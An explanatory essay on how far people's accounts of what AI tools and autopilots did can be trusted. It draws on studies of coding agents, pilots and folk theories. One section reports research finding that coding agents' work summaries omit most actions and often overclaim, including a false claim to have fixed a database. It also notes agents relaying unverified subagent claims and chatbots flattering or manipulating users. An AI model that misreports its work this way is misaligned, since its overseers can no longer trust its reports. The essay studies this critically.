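# How reliable are people's accounts of what their AI tools did?

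## What an operator's account contains and how it is formed

An operator account is what a person says or writes about how an automated system or AI tool behaved while they worked with it. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or works alongside the system, such as a pilot with an autopilot or a programmer with a coding assistant. Other people often have little other evidence of what happened, because they were not present and may never see the log, the machine's record of events as they happen.

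A constructed example shows what an operator's account can contain. An analyst has an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little human input) reconcile two ledgers. A week later, a colleague asks how it went, and the analyst says: "It reported that every entry matched. I checked the changes. It found the duplicates and I decided to delete them. It picked them out because the dates were wrong. It saved me a day."

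### Five kinds of claim

The five sentences sound alike, but each makes a different kind of claim and needs different evidence.

"It reported that every entry matched" is a claim about what the operator saw on the screen, and it can be true even if the ledgers disagree. A colleague who repeats it as "every entry matched" is making a claim about the ledgers themselves, which may be false. "I checked the changes" is a claim about what the operator did, which could be anything from opening each altered row to scrolling past a list of them. "It found the duplicates and I decided to delete them" is a claim about who did which part, and it affects who gets credit or blame. If the agent had already marked every duplicate for deletion and the analyst pressed a key to accept, "I decided" is true only in the limited sense that the analyst approved the agent's choice.

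When the analyst says "It picked them out because the dates were wrong", she moves on to why the tool acted. She may well have seen wrong dates, but she did not see them cause the tool's choice. The agent could have matched the entries on invoice numbers, with the wrong dates a coincidence. When she says "It saved me a day", she is comparing the afternoon she spent with the day she thinks the work would have taken without the tool. The agent's log could settle some of these claims, but it doesn't record how long the work would have taken without the tool.

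### What reaches the operator

After an AI tool acts, a screen displays part of what it did. The operator notices some of the display, remembers some of what she noticed, interprets it, and tells a colleague. Each of these steps can lose information or introduce errors.

Designers decide what a cockpit display shows. It usually includes the autopilot's mode, which determines how the system responds to an input, so the same turn of a knob can have different effects in different modes. A pilot who misses a mode change may encounter an automation surprise, in which the system does something the pilot did not expect or fails to do something the pilot expected. With AI agents, by contrast, much of what the operator reads about the work is text the agent generated.

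That text leaves out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' closing summaries with the logs of the same sessions. They studied 5,851 sessions from real developers, containing 355,942 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). The average summary referred to about one action in eleven. They also gave a language model only the summary and asked it to list the kinds of action behind it. The model recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

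Much of this omission is harmless, since operators don't need a list of the forty files an agent opened while looking for one line. A more serious problem is that operators can't treat a thin summary as a sign of bad work, because neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. The summaries also resembled the agent's stated plan more closely as the actual work departed from it. An operator who relies on the summary may therefore mistake what the agent planned to do for what it did.

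Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about whether the summaries contain falsehoods, because their automatic check failed its test. The model doing the checking had passed 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder found unsupported by the log. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports from the same corpus by hand and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 they sampled, or 37%. They counted claims that went further than the records could support as well as claims that the records contradicted, so the share of reports with a plain falsehood is presumably lower.

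One of their cases shows how a sincere person can come to repeat such a claim. A user's database was failing with errors about missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because each block of database commands began with a comment, which made the new code discard every command it was meant to run. If a manager had called before the restart, the user would have said in good faith that the agent had fixed the database.

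Operators do not notice everything on the display. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) points out that when developers review an agent's code, the ordinary tools show them the changed lines and the agent's own description of those changes. The full record of what the agent read, ran and abandoned exists but is often too long to use. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and only 41 of 203 reported logging or auditing what their agents did. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described reading the agent's closing summary and concluding, "okay, it did the right thing based on what it said."

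That developer also looked at the code, so the summary was not the only evidence, but the remark describes a common situation. When an operator knows what the agent did only from its summary, the operator's account is second-hand, and a colleague who hears it gets the story third-hand. Some agents also split a job among subagents, which can add another step. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for its model Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

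The analyst's first sentence, "It reported that every entry matched", is the best formed of the five because it attributes the claim to the agent, which most people would not have done.

### Remembering and explaining

The operator then has to remember what they noticed until somebody asks. Details fade, and so does source memory, which is memory for where something came from. The analyst may remember that the duplicates had to be removed but forget whether that was her idea or the agent's. Experiments on memory and credit test that confusion directly.

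People usually fill gaps in memory from a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves that they use to predict and explain it. Researchers use the term "folk theory" for an informal explanation of a technology that users have built up from experience and hearsay. The analyst believes that reconciliation software looks at dates, and the duplicates had odd dates, so it is easy to conclude that the dates explain what the software did.

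The classic argument about explanations of this sort concerns people explaining themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people who explain their own judgments and choices do not consult a memory of the mental process. They judge which causes would plausibly produce such a result, and report those. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical. People nevertheless chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and not one of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer raised it, virtually all denied it. (Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.)

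A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is more relevant to operators because it compared people who had gone through an experience with people who had only heard it described. Women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five factors, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed from one-line descriptions how such factors would affect them.

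The readers and the outsiders gave nearly the same answers, with correlations between .77 and .99. Both groups were right about ratings of intelligence, where the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects and the outsiders' guesses .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the true effects (−.31, .14 and .11), and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson explain the difference by saying that the culture has a clear rule about what counts as a sign of intelligence but none for the other three. They therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, which a correct report passes only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider with a general description of the situation.

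Critics objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. The article still became famous, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called its legacy mixed and observed that no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

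Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the most useful reply by asking when people can report on their thinking, rather than whether they can. In their model, a person can report what she paid attention to while it is still in short-term memory, which holds the small amount she has in mind at the moment. A few seconds of another demanding task, such as counting backwards in sevens, can erase it. She must then retrieve the information from long-term memory, where recall is less complete and depends on the cue she gets. If she never paid attention to the information, she has nothing to retrieve and infers an answer.

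Ericsson and Simon then re-examined the studies that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed and found that most had asked for reports under conditions where the model predicts failure. Some questions gave so much background that people could answer sensibly without remembering anything, and some were asked too late. Others asked for things people had never had in memory, such as how they would have reacted under different conditions. Under better conditions, reports could be very accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule before placing each card, and their placements broke the stated rule in 11 of 34,408 trials.

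Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know what they were attending to, what they felt, what they planned, and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon replied that their model predicts people will report exactly these things well.

Neither article is about explaining machines, so applying them to an operator requires a small inference. People may have some private access to their own minds, but they have none to the workings of an AI agent, so an operator who explains why the tool acted is in an outsider's position. Nisbett and Wilson's test suggests giving her explanation as much weight as one from anyone else who knows the tool equally well and has had the situation described to them. If a stranger in accounts would also have guessed "because the dates were wrong", the analyst's presence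 at the time adds little support for that explanation.

The analyst can still be right. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to give accurate explanations where they know the formal rules, as stockbrokers and car mechanics do in their trades. If the analyst had instructed the agent to flag entries with mismatched dates, she has good grounds for her explanation, but she is reporting the instruction and assuming the agent followed it. Long experience with a tool helps less than one might hope. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments in which people saw associations that did not exist because a theory led them to expect them, and missed strong ones because they had no theory that predicted them. Having the agent explain itself does not settle the matter either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer, so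 an operator who repeats the agent's explanation is passing on another unverified report.

By Ericsson and Simon's conditions, the remaining statements in the ledger account differ in reliability. The analyst paid attention to the closing message, so she can probably report it, most accurately on the same afternoon. "I checked the changes" is less reliable than it seems. Ericsson and Simon point out that a person describing how she works may be recalling her general procedure rather than the particular occasion, and that often-repeated actions leave few intermediate steps to recall. Someone who always checks may therefore say that she checked without remembering whether she did so this time. "It saved me a day" is like an answer to one of their questions about conditions that never occurred. The analyst has no memory of doing this reconciliation by hand, so she must estimate how long it would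 have taken.

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people's explanations become more stereotyped as the time between an event and the report grows, because people forget the actual circumstances but remember their theories about what causes such events. An account of an AI tool given months later may mostly record what its users generally believe about such tools.

### Telling someone, and why they ask

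The last step is social, because an operator who saw correctly and remembers well still chooses what to tell others. Specialists in workplace safety distinguish work-as-imagined, the assumptions people hold about how a job should go, from work-as-done, which is how it actually goes. HindSight (2017), an air traffic safety magazine, traces the contrast to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Steven Shorrock, a human-factors specialist at the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, has added the term work-as-disclosed for what people say or write about the work. His *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (2020) gives several reasons why this differs from work-as-done. The speaker may not know the work well, may find the technical details hard to convey, or may fear the consequences of speaking openly.

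An operator account is work-as-disclosed, and the clearest evidence of how fear affects such accounts comes from hospitals. *I know I shouldn't but …* describes a nurse who denied in an interview ever using workarounds when giving medicines, although researchers had watched the nurse use them. In a group discussion with senior staff, the same nurse agreed that workarounds were a normal part of the day. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, found that written incident reports contained little about staff behaviour or conflict, although interviewees described these as important. The study attributes the gap to the risk staff take when they write about such things in a report that carries their name.

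People leave some kinds of failure out of their accounts more than others. In *Making soft intelligence hard*, hospital staff were much happier to report failures of systems and equipment than concerns about a colleague's conduct or competence. If operators of AI tools behave the same way, managers will hear "the agent deleted the wrong rows" more often than "I approved the deletion without looking." Operators may also leave out the tool's part, for instance when they have used a tool that their employer forbids. Shorrock's slides *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (2024) use the category "taboo" for work that people do but do not disclose.

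People still ask for accounts despite all this, in research interviews, incident reports and studies of everyday work, partly because asking is easier than observing. Petersson, Määttä and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system*, asked seven working groups for permission to observe them, and two agreed. They classed most of what their interviewees told them as work-as-disclosed and used the observed meetings for work-as-done. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* set out to describe work-as-done in two hospitals, but relied on interviews with eight professionals in each. In Shorrock's terms, what it called work-as-done was work-as-disclosed.

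A better reason than cost is that some facts about a job exist only in somebody's experience of it. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* makes this case for patients, who are often the only people to see their care from beginning to end, since each department's records cover only a part. Operators of AI tools can similarly know things that the log doesn't record. The log would list the analyst's deletions and the minute she made them, but if she had first phoned a supplier to find out whether two invoices were for one delivery, only she could tell anyone about the call.

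## What pilots say about their autopilots

Airline pilots are a useful test of operator accounts because they are well placed to give accurate ones. They train on the systems they use, and many have thousands of hours of practice. The software follows fixed rules, so an expert can usually tell whether a pilot's explanation is right. Researchers have collected such accounts since the 1980s, when airlines were introducing flight management systems, computers that can steer an aircraft along a programmed route from shortly after takeoff until after landing.

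### Surprised after years of practice

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) describes a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. For most of them, the 757 was their first highly automated aircraft. Wiener reported that pilots in highly automated cockpits kept asking "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" A pilot who looks at the right display can usually see what the autopilot is doing, but displays rarely show why.

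Wiener also asked pilots to agree or disagree with statements about the 757. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports that, among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener nonetheless listed "high enthusiasm" for the 757 among his findings, alongside reservations about safety.

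About ten years later, for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline to rate 15 of Wiener's statements. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and got 562 usable ones back. The statement about surprises averaged 3.37 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This was only slightly below Wiener's result, although these pilots typically had more than twice as many hours on the aircraft as Wiener's.

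Within the group, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft agreed less strongly that the automation surprised them and more strongly that they always knew which mode it was in. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that pilots grow more comfortable with automation as they use it. But comfort can come from understanding or habit, and a survey of attitudes cannot separate the two.

Hutchins and colleagues also added a statement of their own, that the pilot always consults the flight mode annunciator, the small display that shows the active mode. Pilots mostly agreed, with an average of 3.61. The researchers had expected some pilots to report what the official procedure told them to do rather than what they did, and could not tell how many had. Several pilots admitted that they did not always look, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

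The same group later questioned how much the answers reflected experience. For *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft, they interviewed pilots who had just begun training for the Airbus A320 and had not yet flown it. Pilots who had flown other automated aircraft and pilots who had flown none raised the same sorts of concern. One described wondering "why is this thing not descending?" in an aircraft he had never flown. The researchers used the beliefs they found in these interviews to predict whether the answers to each survey statement would cluster around one opinion or split between two. Nine of their ten predictions were right.

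That test is weaker than it looks because the researchers already had the survey answers when they made their predictions, and they based some predictions on general knowledge of pilots' training and professional pride. The interviews still resemble Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant experiment, in which outsiders answered much as participants did. A pilot who says that the autopilot surprises her may be recalling particular occasions or repeating what pilots generally say about autopilots.

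### The climb that did not stop

Many surprises involve modes, and the hardest to follow are those that begin without anyone pressing a button. One example comes from a questionnaire that Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave to airline pilots for *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (2017).

An air traffic controller clears an aircraft to climb to a new altitude. The pilot sets that altitude in a window on the autopilot's control panel, and the aircraft begins to climb. As it nears the altitude, the autopilot switches by itself into a capture mode, which is meant to level the aircraft off, and a display flashes "ACQ", for "acquire". Just then the controller assigns a new altitude, below the aircraft's current one. The pilot sets it in the same window, but the aircraft keeps climbing.

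Once the autopilot is in capture mode, it no longer responds to the new setting, so an action that worked a minute earlier now fails even though nothing has broken. Mauro and colleagues point out that flying by hand has no equivalent. The autopilot switches modes at an altitude that varies with the aircraft's energy, roughly its combination of speed and height, so pilots cannot memorize a fixed number, and the cockpit only sometimes displays the altitude. Researchers call it a mode error when a pilot acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another, and they call the state of mind behind the error mode confusion.

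A pilot who reported this event might say, "I set the new altitude and it ignored me." That would be a fair account of what she did and saw, but it would not help anyone work out why it happened unless she also remembered what was flashing at the time.

Sarter and Woods describe a fatal accident that began with almost the same action, the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. On that aircraft, choosing a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target put the autopilot into a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the autopilot lowered the nose to hold the chosen speed and did not apply the programmed altitude limits. The crew did not discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within the 200 feet, had no reason to expect a change of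 mode, and so may not have been watching for one.

In both cases a pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off. One aircraft kept climbing and the other descended with almost no power. Even an expert who knew exactly what each pilot had done could not have predicted the aircraft's response without knowing its type and mode.

### What pilots knew and what they could use

To get more detail than ratings could give, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, asking them to describe surprises they had experienced, and 135 replied. The largest group of problems concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer works out a descent path and flies it. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not see how the computer arrived at the path, and so could not always anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another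 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

In one of these reports, the aircraft stayed level when it should have started down, even though every relevant system was switched on. The crew eventually worked out that they had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer after a controller told them to stay at 29,000 feet instead of climbing to 31,000. By then the speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path.

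Pilots can describe only the surprises they have noticed and remembered, so Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning the 737-300. They then tested 20 airline pilots in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers designed the trip to test the weak points found in the earlier work, and they asked questions during the flight.

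Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. More than 14 fell short on seven other tasks, most of which involved unusual situations or predicting what the system would do next.

Before takeoff, for example, the researchers asked each pilot how he or she would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots on this aircraft, the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to takeoff power, so if the pilot only pulls the levers back, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Thirteen of those did not understand how it worked during takeoff, while the other three could describe it correctly in the debriefing but had not applied what they knew. The remaining four pilots gave the right response at once, but one of them could not explain it and thought he was following standard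 procedure.

Being able to state something therefore did not guarantee that a pilot could do it, or the reverse. One weakness of the evidence is that the pilots only said what they would do in an abandoned takeoff and never performed one. Some argued afterwards that they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would think of holding them. Other results came from actual flying, in which eight of the 20 pilots switched on the automatic approach mode without first setting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

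During the final descent in the simulator, the researchers also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that gives the correct angle down to the runway. The main sign of the failure was that some markings disappeared from a display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display and the researchers did not time them precisely. A pilot in that position could sincerely report that the display had looked normal.

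The 14 pilots who had flown the aircraft in service did markedly better than the trainees on three tasks, and they rarely forgot to switch on a mode after entering new targets. But Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots were overconfident, because they showed more and worse problems in the simulator than the surveys had suggested. One pilot told them afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The comparison is rough, since different people took part in the surveys and the simulator study, and the researchers had chosen the simulator tasks to find gaps. Pilots may be overconfident because they get by with a few familiar methods and seldom meet the situations that would expose what they don't know.

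Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together this work and their later studies with surveys, incident reports and full-mission simulations. They concluded that surprises were most likely when the system acted without an immediate instruction, the pilot's mental model had gaps, and the cockpit gave weak feedback about what the system was doing. They also found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays.

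### Five surprises to explain

Mauro and colleagues gave airline pilots short descriptions of events in which the automation worked as designed but surprised the crew. They asked the pilots to list as many explanations for each event as they could, whether or not it could happen on the aircraft they currently flew. Of the 202 pilots who took part, 178 gave usable answers.

There were five scenarios, including the altitude capture described above:

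- **Localizer.** A controller gives the aircraft a sharp turn towards the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline. The aircraft flies through the beam and tries to rejoin it from the other side.
- **Takeoff.** Just after takeoff the pilot switches on the autopilot and selects a turn away from a hill, but the aircraft climbs straight ahead.
- **Altitude capture.** The controller changes the altitude as the aircraft is about to level off, and it continues to climb.
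- **Runway change.** The pilot correctly enters a new runway, but the aircraft holds its heading and does not join the new approach.
- **Descent path.** The pilot correctly programs a descent, but the aircraft does not meet the altitude limits at points along the route.

Every pilot got the takeoff scenario. Half were randomly assigned to also get the localizer and descent-path scenarios, and the other half got altitude capture and the runway change.

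The researchers coded an explanation as "complete" if it said how the conditions in the scenario could have caused the system's behavior, and as "correct" if it named an accurate cause without saying how it produced that behavior. Both counted as acceptable. The other codes were "solution", for a fix with no explanation, "non-answer", for a reply that ignored the stated conditions, "unknown", for a reply the researchers could not interpret, and "wrong". Pilots gave an average of 1.5 explanations per scenario, so the researchers grouped the results by whether all, some or none of a pilot's explanations were acceptable.

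| Scenario | Pilots | All acceptable | Some acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer | 89 | 83.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Altitude capture | 89 | 49.4% | 9.0% | 41.6% |
| Takeoff | 178 | 48.3% | 19.7% | 32.0% |
| Runway change | 89 | 29.2% | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Descent path | 89 | 21.3% | 18.0% | 60.7% |

The article's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures appear to be counts of pilots. Nineteen pilots gave only acceptable explanations of the descent path, and 86 did so for the takeoff.

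The most informative comparison is between the localizer, where 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations, and the descent path, where 21% did. The same 89 pilots answered both, so differences between groups of pilots cannot explain the drop.

Mauro and colleagues attribute the result to what a pilot can see and work out. An aircraft that approaches the localizer too fast, too close in and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it, and a pilot flying by hand would have the same trouble. She can therefore explain the autopilot's behaviour from her own experience of flying. That experience does not help in the takeoff scenario, because no rule of manual flying forbids an early turn. The autopilot will not turn until the aircraft reaches a certain height. In most aircraft, the cockpit does not display this height and the pilot cannot adjust it. Altitude capture is similar, and in both cases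 the pilot has to remember a fact about the system's logic.

For the last two scenarios, the pilot also needs to know how the flight computer stores and uses its data. Approach procedures usually start from a particular runway, so changing the runway can leave a gap in the programmed route. If the computer does not close the gap, the aircraft continues on its last valid heading. No gap appears if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, so to her the same entry sometimes works and sometimes does not. In the descent scenario, success depends on the aircraft's position, height, speed and energy relative to each target. The computer does not show the pilot this calculation, and it does not always warn her when the aircraft cannot meet a target.

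Five scenarios cannot show that hidden data alone caused the decline. The harder ones also involved more complicated logic and had less in common with manual flying. But the explanation fits the earlier survey, in which pilots complained most about vertical navigation and said they could not see how the computer calculated the path.

Neither rank, years of flying, total hours nor recent hours predicted how well pilots explained the events, although captains in the study averaged 10,854 flying hours and first officers 2,418. Hours in automated aircraft did not predict it either, and pilots with more of those hours tended to do slightly worse. Captains nevertheless rated the flight management system as more reliable, more predictable and easier to understand than first officers did. This helps with the question that Hutchins and colleagues left open. Pilots do become more comfortable with automation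 over time, but their comfort is poor evidence that they can explain it.

Pilots who considered the system predictable did give better explanations, perhaps because it is easier to predict a system one understands. The effect was modest, so this attitude is not a safe guide to the quality of a single pilot's explanation.

The "wrong" category included implausible causes, blank answers and answers from pilots who said they did not know. The 61% with no acceptable explanation of the descent path were therefore not all confidently mistaken, and pilots who admitted they didn't know had not misled anyone. An explanation counted as acceptable if it gave a cause that could have produced the event. Such an explanation can still be wrong, and after a real incident an investigator needs to know what actually caused the event.

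### What the cockpit would add

Unlike a pilot in the air, a pilot reading a paragraph in a discussion session cannot look at the mode display, feel the aircraft move, ask a colleague or try another setting. Some of the pilots were also explaining events that could not happen on the aircraft they flew. People might therefore do much better with their own equipment in front of them.

The objection is strongest for altitude capture. The questionnaire mentioned the flashing "ACQ", but a pilot may recall what the letters mean more easily when she sees them on her own display than when she reads about them. The objection is weaker for the runway change and the descent path, because the cockpit does not show the data that would explain those events. A pilot who was there would see more clearly what the aircraft did but would learn little more about why.

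The questionnaire was also easier than a real flight in some ways. The pilots did not have to fly an aircraft while answering, or pick out the relevant facts from everything else a crew deals with. Two scenarios included the fact that the pilot had programmed the computer correctly, which a real crew could not take for granted. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, many pilots misunderstood the system even with the cues in front of them.

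The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a pilot correctly explains a surprise on her own aircraft, especially if she has had time to consult the manual. The ranking of the scenarios is more reliable. A pilot's explanation deserves more weight when the autopilot faced a problem she knows from flying by hand, and less when it depends on a calculation she could not see.

### Reports that pilots volunteer

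Pilots in the United States can report incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme connected with NASA. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) searched the system's 2012 reports from airline crews for mentions of automation. They found 558 such reports, of which 234 described an automation surprise.

They could identify what had set off the surprise in 213 cases. Of these, 140 (66%) involved an error by the pilots in operating the system. About half of these errors occurred while the crew was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and another fifth while it was dealing with an equipment problem.

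Some pilots understood afterwards what had happened. Others did not, but they described the events well enough for Trippe and Mauro to identify a probable cause. An account can be valuable even if its author cannot explain the event, or explains it wrongly, as long as she says what she did and saw, and in what order.

The reports were less useful when pilots blamed an equipment fault, because they rarely contained enough information to confirm it. Many crews said they had contacted maintenance, but they seldom reported what the engineers found. Trippe and Mauro had no flight recorder data to compare with the reports, whereas investigators later had such data for Lion Air flight 043. *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (Orlady, 1991) describes another way to fill such gaps, in which researchers telephoned pilots who had reported incidents in automated aircraft and asked them prepared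 questions, while keeping the reports anonymous.

Voluntary reports also cannot show how common surprises are, because nobody knows how many pilots had one and did not report it. Sarter and Woods noted that the scheme's reports cover only incidents serious enough to threaten safety. A survey of a representative sample can better measure how common surprises are. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than a tenth of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, so the typical surprise is evidently much milder than those in the American reports.

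Both methods miss cases where the crew would have been surprised but never noticed anything wrong. In 149 of the 234 American reports, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. When the aircraft had strayed sideways from its course, air traffic control spotted the error before the pilots did in 63% of cases. Some of those pilots might never have noticed the error, or reported it, if the controller had not called them.

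Researchers also disagree about what a surprise is. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) used a field survey to compare two models. In the first, the problem lies with the individual pilot, who should have known or noticed something and did not. In the second, called "sensemaking", people and equipment produce understanding together, and people keep revising it as events unfold. A surprise is then the moment when events stop fitting the crew's current understanding. The survey data fitted the sensemaking model well.

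If that model is right, a pilot who says "it suddenly stopped following the plan" is reliable about when her own expectation failed, but may be wrong about when the trouble began. The crew whose aircraft would not descend were surprised at the top of the descent, but the cause was the cruising altitude they had left unchanged in the computer some time before. Trippe and Mauro suspect that this pattern is common. More than half of the surprises they studied came during arrival and approach, and one explanation they offer is that the extra work before landing exposes problems that went unnoticed earlier in the flight.

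## Interviews on how users think AI works

Most people who use an AI tool have no formal training in how it works and rely on folk theories instead. Researchers were interviewing people about their folk theories of machines decades before today's chatbots, including in an influential study of household thermostats.

### The thermostat as a valve

For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about heating their homes, including 12 who discussed their thermostats in detail. He found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the temperature set on the dial. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace puts out, as a gas pedal controls an engine. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but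 essentially correct. The valve theory is wrong for an ordinary home furnace, which runs at one constant rate.

People who hold these theories set the thermostat differently when they come home to a cold house and want it at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A valve theorist turns the dial to 85 to warm the house faster and turns it down later. A feedback theorist sets it to 68, because the air will reach 68 at the same moment either way. From a few small studies, Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

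The valve theory works fairly well for the people who hold it. When the air in a cold house first reaches 68, the walls, the furniture and people's clothes are still cold, so briefly overheating the air does make people comfortable sooner. Turning the dial up in very cold weather also helps in houses where some rooms lose heat faster than others. The theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat. One woman's husband wrongly concluded from the more accurate feedback theory that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning. The main drawbacks of the valve theory are constant fiddling with the dial and wasted fuel when someone forgets to turn it back down.

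Someone can use a machine successfully for years and still be wrong about how it works. For example, a man who says "I turned it up to 85 and the furnace ran hotter, so I warmed up sooner" may be right that he felt warm sooner but wrong that the furnace ran hotter.

### A filter that users did not know about

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 did not know that the site's software left some of their friends' posts out of the news feed. The researchers then showed each person a list of everything their friends had posted, beside the posts that had appeared in the feed.

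Until then, the 25 had explained missing posts in other ways. They thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Some believed that friends had chosen to hide posts from them. "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person," one participant said.

These people had correctly noticed that a friend's posts did not appear. But if asked why, they would have talked about the friend or themselves, without mentioning software. An operator's account can leave out the tool's role because the operator doesn't know the tool had one.

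The users who knew about the filter had not been on Facebook longer than the others, and the feed had not hidden a larger share of their friends' posts, but they did post more and change their settings more often. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, and they mentioned that Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people need to engage actively with such a system to discover it. Awareness could also have led to the engagement, since people who know about a filter have a reason to adjust it.

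Those who knew about the filter had theories about how it worked, and acted on them. One avoided interacting with certain people so that their posts would stop appearing. Another believed the feed had a limited number of places, and that unfollowing one friend made room for a new one. The group's follow-up study, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), identified ten folk theories among 40 Facebook users.

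DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, asked where such theories come from. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, and had them arrange cards to show which factors they thought determined who saw their posts. Nearly all drew on what they had seen on the site, and half combined this with what they had heard from friends or the media. One student from India noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, and concluded that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post. The student changed tactics and reported reaching more of the intended audience but, as with the valve theory, this success does not show that the explanation was right.

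The interviewers also tested how firmly people held their theories by handing them extra cards with factors the participants had not mentioned. About 61% of participants had theories that the researchers classed as malleable. One of them had stated a theory as fact but called it a guess when the interviewer questioned it. Another 29% had rigid theories and tended to rely on their own observations and inferences, with little outside input. A confident explanation may therefore rest on fewer sources than a hesitant one. DeVito and colleagues could not say whether confident explanations were also less accurate, because they did not know how the feeds worked either.

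### Explaining what a chatbot said

A news feed only selects posts, whereas a chatbot replies in the first person, so users have more reason to explain a chatbot's behavior as they would a human's. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain manipulative replies from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They interviewed 34 regular users, all under 30, who read a neutral reply and a manipulative one for each of 11 scripted situations. In one manipulative reply, the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor. In others, it praised a user for stopping medication or recommended products the user hadn't asked about.

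What people noticed depended partly on what they expected of chatbots. Of the 34, 31 saw the product recommendations as manipulative, but only 17 said so of excessive flattery, which others took for ordinary politeness. (The article's overall recognition figures conflict, so the order of the situations is more dependable than the exact rates.)

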